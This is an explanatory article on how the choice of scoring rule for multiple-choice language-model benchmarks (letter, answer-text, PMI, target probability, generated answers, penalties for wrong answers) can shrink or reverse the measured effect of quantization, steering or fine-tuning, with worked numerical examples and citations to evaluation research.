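# How the scoring rule for multiple-choice benchmarks can reverse the measured effect of an intervention on a language model

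## Ways of scoring a multiple-choice answer

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a few answer options and one correct answer, used to test a language model. The model only assigns probabilities to text, so researchers need a scoring rule to turn those probabilities, or a reply the model writes, into a chosen option and a score. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open-weight model, to 4 bits per weight and tested it on 2,000 HaluEval questions, each with one correct and one hallucinated answer. After compression, accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points when they scored the text of the answers, but fell by 13.6 points when they scored the letters A and B.

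### One question and its prompts

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. These products quickly become tiny, so evaluators use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. A token's log-probability is zero if the token is certain and negative otherwise, so adding a token to a string can never raise the total.

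An invented question asks, "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" The options are "carbon dioxide", which is correct, and "oxygen". The probabilities below for this question are also invented, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Scoring rules differ in what the prompt shows the model and in which string the evaluator then scores as its continuation. A bare prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:". A lettered prompt also lists "A. carbon dioxide" and "B. oxygen" before the word "Answer:". After the lettered prompt an evaluator can look up the probability of a letter or the probability of a whole answer text. After the bare prompt only the text makes sense, because the letters do not yet stand for anything. (Evaluators often put a few solved questions in front of either prompt, so that the model can pick up the format.)

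### Scoring the letter

Letter scoring uses the lettered prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token:

choice = the letter L with the largest P(L | lettered prompt)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "A", 0.45 to "B" and 0.25 to other tokens. B (oxygen) is the more probable letter, so the item counts as wrong. The 0.25 on other tokens doesn't affect the score. Some evaluators rescale the letter probabilities to sum to one, here 0.40 and 0.60, but this doesn't change the choice.

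*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the same formula for four letters and points out that, to score well, the model must find the correct phrase and then map it to its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate named this mapping "symbol binding" in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022). The evaluator must also decide which tokens to count for each letter, because a letter with a space before it and the same letter without one can be different tokens. Abbas and colleagues add the probabilities of both forms together.

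### Scoring the answer's text

Answer-text scoring, also known as cloze scoring, uses the bare prompt. The evaluator appends each option to it separately, so the model never sees the alternatives, and compares log-probabilities. For an answer a that consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, after a prompt x, the summed score is

sum(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Let "oxygen" be a single token with a probability of 0.25 and therefore a score of −1.39. Let "carbon dioxide" be two tokens, with 0.20 for "carbon" and 0.90 for "dioxide" once "carbon" is there. The product is 0.18 and the score −1.71, so oxygen wins. Raw sums tend to favour short answers in this way, and the usual correction is to divide by length:

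mean(a) = sum(a) / n

The scores become −0.86 for carbon dioxide and −1.39 for oxygen, and the item now counts as right.

Evaluators who adjust for answer length divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, characters or bytes. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that with tokens, two models that split text differently can assign an answer the same log-probability but receive different scores. This matters less when comparing one model before and after a change, since its way of splitting text normally stays the same, but the unit still affects how long options score relative to short ones. Published labels do not always make clear which unit an evaluator used. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines acc_norm, a standard output of the LM Evaluation Harness (a widely used open-source testing program), as accuracy after division by bytes. *OLMES*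 (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, describes the program's normalisation as division by characters, which is equivalent to dividing by bytes for plain English text. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025), which used the same program, describes acc_norm as division by tokens.

Another correction removes the general popularity of a wording. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the answer's log-probability after the question with its log-probability after a neutral prompt u that leaves the question out:

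PMI(a) = log P(a | x) − log P(a | u)

Suppose the model assigns "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.0004 and "oxygen" a probability of 0.002 after the single word "Answer:". Including the question makes "carbon dioxide" 450 times as likely and "oxygen" 125 times as likely. The scores are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 6.11 and 4.83, so this rule selects "carbon dioxide".

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the reason for this correction, which is that different wordings of one idea compete for the same probability. If the model also gives 0.30 to "CO2" after the bare prompt, the right idea holds a total of 0.48, nearly twice oxygen's 0.25. But the benchmark lists only one wording of that idea, so the summed score favours oxygen. PMI raises the scores of answers whose exact wording is improbable after a neutral prompt, rather than adding the wordings'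 probabilities together. Its result therefore depends on the choice of neutral prompt. Holtzman and colleagues use a short phrase from the task, such as "because" for questions about causes, while Abbas and colleagues use "Answer:" alone.

An evaluator can also show the lettered options in the prompt but score the text of each answer. The formula for the sum is the same, with the lettered prompt in place of x. Suppose the model gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.10 and "oxygen" 0.04 after that prompt. Both are low because the model puts most of the probability on the letters. The scores are −2.30 and −3.22, so this method selects carbon dioxide, whereas letter scoring selected oxygen after the same prompt.

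Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compare three procedures to separate the effect of the display from that of the scored string. They score the answer texts after a list of options without letters, score the same texts after a list with letters, and then score the letters after that second list. The first two procedures differ only in the display, and the last two only in the scored string. Luo and colleagues sum the scores without dividing by length, so differences in string length can also affect the comparison between texts and letters.

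The name of a scoring procedure doesn't reliably identify it. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, call a format "hybrid" when the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores their text. Cho and colleagues use the same word for a prompt that shows the letters. *Beyond Metrics* describes another variant, which scores the letter followed by the answer's text.

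### Scoring an answer named in advance

Under letter and answer-text scoring the options compete and one of them wins. Target-answer scoring dispenses with the contest. The evaluator names one answer t beforehand and reports how strongly the model favours it, either as a probability or as a margin over a rival answer r:

probability = P(t | x)

margin = log P(t | x) − log P(r | x)

With the bare prompt, the target "carbon dioxide" has a probability of 0.18 and a margin of −0.33 over "oxygen". The negative margin means that "oxygen" is ahead.

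The probability score also has variants. Qian and colleagues distinguish the probability of the correct answer, 0.18 here, from its share of the total probability of the listed options, which is 0.18 out of 0.43, or 0.42. *LUMOS* (2026) corrects an answer's probability for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, which is the same as exponentiating the mean score. Exponentiating a PMI score may not give a probability. For carbon dioxide the result is 450, and Qian and colleagues warn that their measure can exceed one when it uses PMI.

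Margins are common when a test depends on the contrast between two particular answers. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) scored GPT-3 on passages that could end with the name of either of two places, and subtracted the log-probability of the second place from that of the first. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured how much such a margin changed when the experimenters edited the model's internal state, then divided the average change by the average gain from a reference edit. A result of 0 means no average improvement, and 1 means an average gain equal to that of the reference edit.

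"Target-answer scoring" is a convenient label rather than a standard term. Some writers may use it for scoring the full text of a given answer, which is what *LUMOS* does. In work on interventions, the target is often the answer the intervention is meant to produce, which can be false. If an experimenter tried to push the model towards "oxygen", then oxygen would be the target, with a margin of +0.33, and a successful push would make the model less accurate. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "target option" for the correct reading of a non-literal remark. Readers therefore need to know which answer was the target to interpret a reported rise in its score.

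### Scoring what the model writes

In generated-answer scoring the model writes a reply, and a separate procedure g reads an option out of it:

choice = g(reply)

The procedure g may be a parser (a short program that searches for a pattern) or a judge (a person or another model). The evaluator also has to choose how the model generates its reply. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, while with sampling it draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a second run can give a different reply.

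Suppose the evaluator shows the lettered options and asks for a full sentence, and the model writes "Plants absorb CO2 from the air." A parser that looks for a separate letter A or B finds none. A parser that looks for the words of an option also fails, because the reply has "CO2" where option A has "carbon dioxide." A human judge would count the reply as option A. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, cite the common assumption that the answer to a multiple-choice question is simple to extract, and this reply shows how that assumption can fail. Tsvilodub and colleagues sorted replies of up to 50 tokens by hand instead of using a parser.

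Side by side, the rules give the following for the photosynthesis question.

| Rule | Options in the prompt | Scored string | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | lettered | letter | 0.30 | 0.45 | oxygen |
| Answer text, summed | none | answer text | −1.71 | −1.39 | oxygen |
| Answer text, mean per token | none | answer text | −0.86 | −1.39 | carbon dioxide |
| Answer text, PMI | none | answer text | 6.11 | 4.83 | carbon dioxide |
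| Answer text, options displayed | lettered | answer text | −2.30 | −3.22 | carbon dioxide |
| Target probability | none | target's text | 0.18 | not used | none |
| Target margin | none | both texts | −0.33 | rival | none |
| Generated answer | lettered | none | in other words | absent | depends on the parser or judge |

### From one item to a measured effect

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the answer key. Each item scores one or zero, so, as Qian and colleagues observe, a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer does not increase accuracy until that answer becomes the most probable. Target probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, measures the entire rise.

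An intervention is any change to a model whose effect someone then measures, and four kinds recur in this literature:

- Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and some methods also round the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes as it runs.
- Pruning removes weights, or whole components, that seem to contribute little.
- Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations during a run. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, builds such vectors from the average difference between the model's internal states for correct and for wrong answers.
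- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a selected set of examples, which changes the weights.

The measured effect is the score with the intervention minus the score without it, on the same items and under the same scoring rule. A sign reversal occurs when the measured effect is positive under one rule and negative under another, with the same model, intervention and items. For some pairs of rules, only the signs of the effects can be compared directly. For example, accuracy changes in percentage points and a margin changes in logarithmic units, so a larger number under one rule does not necessarily mean a larger effect.

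Because the items are the same before and after the intervention, evaluators can make a paired comparison, item by item, and see changes that averages hide. When Abbas and colleagues quantized Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to 4 bits, its HaluEval accuracy under mean answer-text scoring rose by only 0.6 points, but 7.8% of the items changed outcome. About 4.2% of the items therefore went from wrong to right and about 3.6% from right to wrong. For outcomes of this kind, they use the exact McNemar test throughout. It uses only the items that changed to check whether gains and losses are more unequal than coin flips would be expected to produce, and for Gemma the imbalance was no larger than that.

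### How the rules arose

Scoring answer text became common with OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, compares the likelihood of each possible completion and, for most tasks, divides by the number of tokens. For ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, it instead divides by the completion's probability after a neutral "Answer: " or "A: ", an early form of the PMI correction. The stated reason for this exception was better results on the development set, the items held back for tuning.

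*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and scored GPT-3 by answer letter. Every GPT-3 prompt ended with "Answer: ", and the prediction was whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model rated most likely. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 reached 43.9%, against 25% for guessing, while the three smaller sizes stayed close to chance. The paper used a different rule for UnifiedQA, a model already trained to answer questions in text, and took the option that shared the most tokens with the model's written output as its prediction. The same table therefore lists 48.9% for UnifiedQA and 43.9% for GPT-3, although the two scores come from different rules.

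Robinson and colleagues were the first to compare cloze and lettered prompts systematically. In 2022 they still called cloze prompting "near-universal", and among papers on large language models they knew of only two, those on Gopher and Chinchilla, that had used lettered prompts for any dataset. In their tests on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3 scored 35.0% under raw answer-text scoring, 46.8% with length normalisation, 57.4% with the neutral-prompt correction and 41.4% with letter scoring. The order was different for Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, which scored 83.0% with letter scoring and 65.6% with the best of the text rules.

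There is no longer a single default scoring method. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes comparing letter tokens after "Answer:" as the standard protocol. In the same year, Abbas and colleagues used mean answer-text scoring as the baseline for their study of quantization, saying it was a common choice in that literature.

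## How a scoring rule can reverse a measured effect

A score is the sum of a true value and an error, so a change in a score also has two parts:

measured change = true change + change in the instrument's error

The instrument is everything used to produce a score from the model: the prompt, the order of the options, the scoring rule and any parser or judge. The equation is true by definition, so defenders of any scoring rule can accept it, but it doesn't establish whether the error can be larger than the true change and have the opposite sign. Abbas and colleagues answer this question with a short derivation for outcomes that are either true or false of each item.

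### Error that stays the same

For a multiple-choice test, let the true outcome be that the model knows the answer to an item. The symbol π stands for the share of items it knows, and m for the share that the instrument marks as right. The instrument's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it marks a known item as right. Its specificity, c, is the probability that it marks an unknown item as wrong. Known items contribute sπ to the score, and unknown items that get credit anyway contribute the rest:

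m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Lucky guesses count as errors in this formula. If a model picks at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, specificity is 0.75 even if there are no other errors.

Let f label the original model and q the model after the intervention. Subtracting one score from the other and rearranging gives

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

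The rearrangement adds and subtracts the score that the changed model would get from the original instrument. The product containing π_q − π_f is therefore the effect of changing the model while the instrument stays as it was, and the rest is the effect of then changing the instrument. If s and c stay the same, only the former remains:

m_q − m_f = (s + c − 1)(π_q − π_f)

The factor s + c − 1 is called Youden's J in medical statistics. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses it to grade language models that act as judges. J equals 1 for a perfect instrument and 0 for either a coin flip (0.5 + 0.5 − 1) or an instrument that marks everything as right (1 + 0 − 1). Any instrument that beats chance without being perfect has a J between 0 and 1, so a constant error makes the measured change smaller than the true one but doesn't change its sign. Only an instrument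 worse than chance, with a negative J, would reverse every effect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge would give a score of 30% to a model that is always wrong and 90% to one that is always right. Both scores are inaccurate, but a true gain of 10 points would still appear as a gain of 6.

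### Error that changes with the intervention

Suppose an intervention raises the share of known items from 0.40 to 0.50. Specificity is 0.9 throughout, but sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6, perhaps because the changed model words its answers in a way that the parser often misses. The scores are

before: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42

after: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.35

The model's true gain is 10 points, but its score falls by 7. In the formula, the true gain adds 0.8 × 0.10, or 8 points, and the loss of sensitivity subtracts 0.3 × 0.50, or 15 points. The two contributions cancel when sensitivity falls to 0.74, so the score would have risen if sensitivity had stayed above that value.

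A drop in specificity can hide damage in the same way. If the share of known items falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.7, with sensitivity fixed at 0.9, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.54. This happens because the scoring rule now counts 30% of the unknown items as known, up from 10%.

Small effects are the easiest to reverse. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives the same decomposition for a language-model judge that compares a product before and after a change. In his example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the true share of good outputs rises by 2.0 points to 65%. If the judge is three percentage points less sensitive to the new outputs, the true gain contributes +1.70 points, the drop in sensitivity contributes −1.95, and the measured effect is −0.25. Schultzberg also shows that the contribution from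 changing error rates can't exceed the larger of the changes in sensitivity and specificity, so with this judge a drift of three points could not reverse a true effect of 20 points.

Testing on more items doesn't help, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found three combinations of judge and dataset in which confidence intervals around the raw judge score contained the true value 0% of the time.

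Epidemiologists call an error differential when it depends on the treatment, and non-differential when it does not. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) notes that in some trials the treatment itself makes the outcome easier or harder to detect. An intervention that changes how a model words its answers has much the same effect. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives a way to judge how strong such an error would have to be to explain a measured effect. If a measured rate falls although nothing has truly changed, either the sensitivity or the false-positive rate (1 − c) must have fallen by at least the same proportion. In the example where the score dropped from 0.42 to 0.35, it fell to 83% of its original value, while sensitivity fell to 67%, which is more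 than enough to explain the whole drop. If sensitivity had fallen only from 0.9 to 0.8, or to 89% of its original value, and the false-positive rate had not changed, at least part of the drop would have to be real.

A scoring rule can reverse a measured effect even when the evaluator uses the same prompt, parser and judge before and after the intervention, because s and c are averages over items and the intervention can change which items the model answers correctly. Suppose a parser recognises 90% of correct answers to factual questions but only 50% of correct answers to calculations, and never credits a wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, a model first answers 40 factual ones correctly and no calculations. After fine-tuning, it answers 25 of each correctly. The number of correct answers rises from 40 to 50, but the expected score falls from 36 to 35. The parser's overall sensitivity has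 dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, although its sensitivity for each kind of question is unchanged.

Fiedler reports a measured difference with the wrong sign in real data, although he compares two models rather than one model before and after an intervention. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When two language models judged the replies, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen with one judge and 11.5 points lower with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's replies, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

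The standard correction for misclassification divides by J. If it uses the same error rates for both sides of the comparison, it undoes the shrinkage but magnifies the effect of the change in the instrument. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the estimated gap grew to −33.0 points with one judge and −21.8 with the other. Evaluators need separate error rates for the original and the changed model, and these may be hard to estimate. With separate rates in the same formula, the interval for one judge ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

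### A preference for a position

Under letter scoring, the error can change because the model guesses differently. Take a test with two options per item on which the correct option always comes first. Before the intervention the model knows 50% of the items, and on the others it picks the first option with a probability of 0.7. Afterwards it knows 60%, and its probability of guessing the first option has fallen to 0.3:

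before: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.85

after: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.72

The model's score drops by 13 points even though it knows more. In the formula, sensitivity stays at 1 and specificity rises from 0.3 to 0.7, because the model now tends to guess the position that never holds the correct answer. The result depends entirely on the position of the correct option.

| | Before | After | Change in points |
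|---|---|---|---|
| Items the model knows | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Score, correct option always first | 85% | 72% | −13 |
| Score, correct option always second | 65% | 88% | +23 |
| Score, both orders averaged | 75% | 80% | +5 |

Averaging scores over the two option orders gives the measured effect the correct sign. An unknown item scores half a point on average regardless of the model's position preference, so specificity is 0.5 before and after the intervention. The measured effect is still half its true size, because s + c − 1 is 0.5. Placing the correct option first on a random half of the items would give the same scores in expectation.

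Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a general version of this arithmetic. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under every letter. Some items always get the same answer, right or wrong, while others flip, meaning that the chosen option changes with the order. When every correct option sits at letter j,

accuracy at j = share of always-correct items + share of flipping items × accuracy of the flipping items at j

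In the example, all the unknown items can be treated as flipping items, with an accuracy of 0.7 when the correct option is first and 0.3 when it is second. The formula also implies that moving the correct options from one letter to another can't change accuracy by more than the share of flipping items, so if a model's answers rarely depend on the order, only a small effect can be reversed this way.

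With two options, the model answers a flipping item (one where its answer changes with the order of the options) correctly in exactly one of the two orders, and averaging over both orders removes the position preference completely. With four options, it can answer a flipping item correctly in none, one, two or three of the four rotations. Averaging still balances the positions, but the average can change when the model's behaviour on uncertain items changes, for instance because it has become better at ruling out one implausible option.

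This risk exists in practice. HaluEval, the test that produced the opposite results for SmolLM2-1.7B, lists the correct answer first on every item in its released order. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization changed how often each of their eight models chose the first option.

### Probability against accuracy

A reversal can also occur when neither score contains an error. Consider two items, each with two options whose probabilities sum to one.

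| | Correct answer's probability before | After | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | wrong, then wrong |
| Item 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | right, then wrong |
| Mean probability | 0.31 | 0.465 | |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 0 | |

Target-answer scoring with the correct answer as the target shows a gain of 15.5 percentage points, while accuracy falls from 50% to zero. The probability of the correct answer rises substantially on item 1 but stays below 0.5, and on item 2 it falls by only 0.04, which is enough to take it below 0.5. An intervention that makes many small changes near this threshold and a few large ones far from it can therefore have effects of opposite sign under the two scoring rules.

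The two scores can even move in opposite directions on a single item if the evaluator doesn't rescale the options' probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the correct answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while the other option's rises from 0.05 to 0.40, both at the expense of text that isn't among the options. The correct answer is now three times as probable, but it is no longer the more probable option. Its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67% to 43%, so the rescaled target probability also falls while the raw one rises.

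Adding the answer choices to a prompt can shift probability in this way. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) argues that this pushes the model towards their exact wording, which raises the choices' combined probability without necessarily helping the model find the right one. An intervention that mainly teaches a model the format of a test could have the same effect.

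### Blank answers and penalties

Letter scoring always produces a choice, but a model that writes its answer can also write "I don't know", and the evaluator then has to decide how to score that response.

Accuracy, which educational testers call number-right scoring, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies several marking schemes from education to language models, contrasts this with negative marking, which deducts 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong answer on an item with n options and nothing for a blank. With four options, the penalty is one third of a point, so a blind guess scores 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average.

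Suppose an intervention makes a model stop leaving blanks on a test of 100 four-option items.

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Number-right score | Score with one-third penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45 | 40.0 |
| After | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Change | +5 | +35 | −40 | +5 | −6.7 |

Blind guessing alone would not produce this reversal. On the 40 blank items, it would yield about 10 right answers, which would raise the number-right score by 10 and leave the penalised score unchanged. The totals in the table are worse than that. One possibility is that the model gets only 5 of the 40 new answers right because it chooses attractive wrong options. Another is that it gets 10 right, as expected from guessing, but now misses 5 items that it used to answer correctly. In that second case, the intervention has damaged the model's performance, but the number-right score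 still rises because the lucky guesses outnumber the lost answers. Item-by-item results would distinguish these cases.

Larger penalties make reversals easier. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering a question left blank raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is one quarter for a penalty of one third, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) lists thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8 for penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points. Suppose a model answers 40 questions it had left blank and gets 16 right, well above chance. Its number-right score rises by 16. Its score rises by 8 with a one-third-point penalty but falls by 8 with a one-point penalty. The sign of the measured effect therefore depends on how bad the evaluator considers a wrong answer.

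Number-right scoring gives zero points for both a blank and a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under right-or-wrong grading, declining to answer always has a lower expected score than the best available guess. An intervention that makes a model more willing to answer therefore has an advantage under number-right scoring.

How much the scoring rule matters depends on whether models leave questions blank. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions and never abstained. Several abstained on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, where GPT-4o declined about 21% of the items when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. *Check The Scoreboard* also reports that its models rarely abstained on two easier benchmarks and did so more on a harder one. Negative marking and number-right scoring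 ranked its 31 models similarly. This is some reassurance for people who compare models, but it is weak evidence about an intervention that targets caution directly, such as fine-tuning a model to admit ignorance.

The study also gave the models different instructions under each scoring rule, so their answers could change along with the scoring. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, an evaluator has to apply both rules to the same answers.

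### Error, or a different quantity

In both the example with the parser that misses correct answers and the example with the penalty, one score goes up and another goes down, but for different reasons. The parser is wrong about what the model wrote, and a person could show this by reading the replies. Number-right scoring and negative marking both correctly count the right, wrong and blank answers to the 100 items but give them different values, so nobody could show in the same way that either rule is wrong.

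Mean probability and accuracy are also both correct in the two-item example, and they describe different ways of using the model. If a user samples answers from the model's probabilities, the expected share of right answers is the mean probability, which rises from 31% to 46.5%. If the user always takes the most probable answer, the share is the accuracy, which falls from 50% to zero.

Whether a score is wrong can depend on the claim it is used to support. In the position example, the fall from 85% to 72% accurately measures the change in how often the model chose correctly when the correct option came first, but it is a measurement artefact if a researcher presents it as a loss of knowledge. Balancing the option orders fixes that problem, just as human labels can expose a faulty parser. More labelling won't make mean probability and accuracy agree, so the researcher has to say which one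 the claim is about.

It is often hard to tell which scoring rule is correct for a multiple-choice test. Human annotators can decide whether a reply is a refusal, but Abbas and colleagues note that no such reference label exists for a multiple-choice scoring rule. They therefore compare the rules with one another. If two rules disagree on the sign of an effect, that alone doesn't show whether one is mistaken or both correctly measure different things.

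Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, encountered this problem with six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. He asked each model to choose among several candidates and to name a fact missing from the profile of one it had rejected. He then added a sentence to that profile, or to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned, and asked again. The edits changed only the prompt. He measured their effect both by the model's written choice and by the probability of the edited candidate's letter when the model had to answer with a single token.

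The two measures had the same sign in all six comparisons between a relevant and an irrelevant sentence in the same profile, but opposite signs in four of the six comparisons of the same sentence in different profiles. On one question about film directors, the relevant sentence made Llama-3.1-8B switch to the edited candidate, while the irrelevant one left its choice unchanged. Yet the irrelevant sentence raised that candidate's probability slightly more, from 0.055 to 0.089, while the relevant one raised it to 0.079. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found no support for any of them.

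## The case for scoring the letter

Some multiple-choice questions have no definite answer without the options. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as one option. "Puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they include a horse. Under answer-text scoring with a bare prompt, which omits the options, "puppy" gets the same log-probability in both cases. The main argument for letter scoring is that it lets the model compare the options.

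### Showing all the options

ARC, a set of school science questions, has an Easy and a Challenge part. Borchmann classified 21% of the Easy questions and 31% of the Challenge questions as "hardly answerable in separation". He then tested eight models on both parts, either scoring each option without showing the others or scoring the letters after a list of all the options. Four of the models had these accuracies:

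| Model | Challenge, options separate | Challenge, options listed | Easy, options separate | Easy, options listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 93% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 95% | 83% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66% | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 82% | 80% | 93% |

The gap between the two parts shrinks from 20 points to 5 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 18 to 3 for Mistral Large. Borchmann concludes that the Challenge part looked hard mainly because of the scoring procedure. The procedure can also change which model scores higher. Mixtral 8x7B is three points ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with the options separate but ten points behind it with the options listed.

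Other benchmarks show the same pattern. On OpenBookQA, Qwen 2.5 72B rises from 47% to 96%, above the human score of 92%. On SIQA, a test about social situations, Llama 3.1 70B rises from 52% to 76%, and the best models then score about five points below people. Earlier researchers had cited a much larger gap as evidence that language models lack social intelligence.

Developers seem to have changed procedure without announcing it. They rarely name the procedure in their technical reports, so Borchmann reran the ARC tests both ways and checked which result matched the published score. He infers that between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta switched to listing the options. If so, the difference between their published scores reflects the change in procedure as well as the change in model.

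Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a similar loss of accuracy with a different method of separating the options. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and took the highest-rated option as the answer. On 78 MMLU questions with an option such as "all of the above", the models scored 12 to 23 points lower this way than when they saw the options together. The method also produced many ties, and for the two smaller open-weight models, the tie-breaking rule determined whether the answer was right on about a fifth of the MMLU questions.

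Letter scoring also spares the evaluator from dividing by length or choosing a neutral prompt, because each candidate is normally a single token. For the same reason, long or unusual wording doesn't directly lower an option's score. One run over the prompt gives the probabilities of all the letters, although Borchmann notes that listing the options takes slightly more computation. People who take the test also see all the options, which makes human scores a fairer comparison. If a commercial model doesn't expose its probabilities, the evaluator can ask it to write a letter and still get a comparable score.

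These arguments are stronger for showing the model the options than for scoring the letter. Borchmann's two procedures differ in both respects, but an evaluator can list the options and still score their text. A higher score also doesn't prove that the measurement is better, since a model that sees all the options may exploit patterns in them, as Borchmann acknowledges. He makes exceptions for yes/no questions, where there is nothing to compare, and for sentence-completion tests such as HellaSwag, where likelihood is the natural score.

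The 31% figure is a serious problem, though, for anyone using separate scoring to measure an intervention on ARC Challenge. If the model can't make the comparison that an item requires, a change in its answer may reflect little more than a change in the probability it assigns to the wording.

### Preferring a letter or a position

The main objection to letter scoring is that a model may favour a letter, or a position in the list, regardless of which option is there. The first option is normally labelled A, so reordering the options does not distinguish a letter preference from a position preference.

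Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off, once for each rotation of the four options. The model chose A all four times, so it was right only when "heat" came first. But in the other three orders, the letter for "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability assigned to the four letters, and A received all the rest. The model evidently had some information about the right answer, but its preference for A outweighed it.

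Such changes of answer are common. Hanna and Feng took the letter each model wrote as its answer, instead of reading the letters' probabilities, and measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes when the options are rotated. On MMLU it was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. On ARC Challenge it ranged from 6% to 30%. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that reordering the options or moving the correct answer on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, changed scores by more than five points in most cases.

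One argument for letter scoring is that the order of the options matters most when the model is unsure. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on up to 12 benchmarks and found that more accurate models changed their answers much less often when the options were reordered (a rank correlation of −0.95). The changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. However, an intervention with a small effect is likely to change the answers to these same questions.

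The flip rate doesn't show which letters gain from the flips. Ok and colleagues measure that imbalance with the positional skew, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers on flipping questions. Llama 3.1 8B shows why both measures are useful. When Hanna and Feng told it to reason before answering, its flip rate on MMLU stayed at about 53%, statistically indistinguishable from before, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. The model's answers still depended on the order about as often, but no position had much advantage any more.

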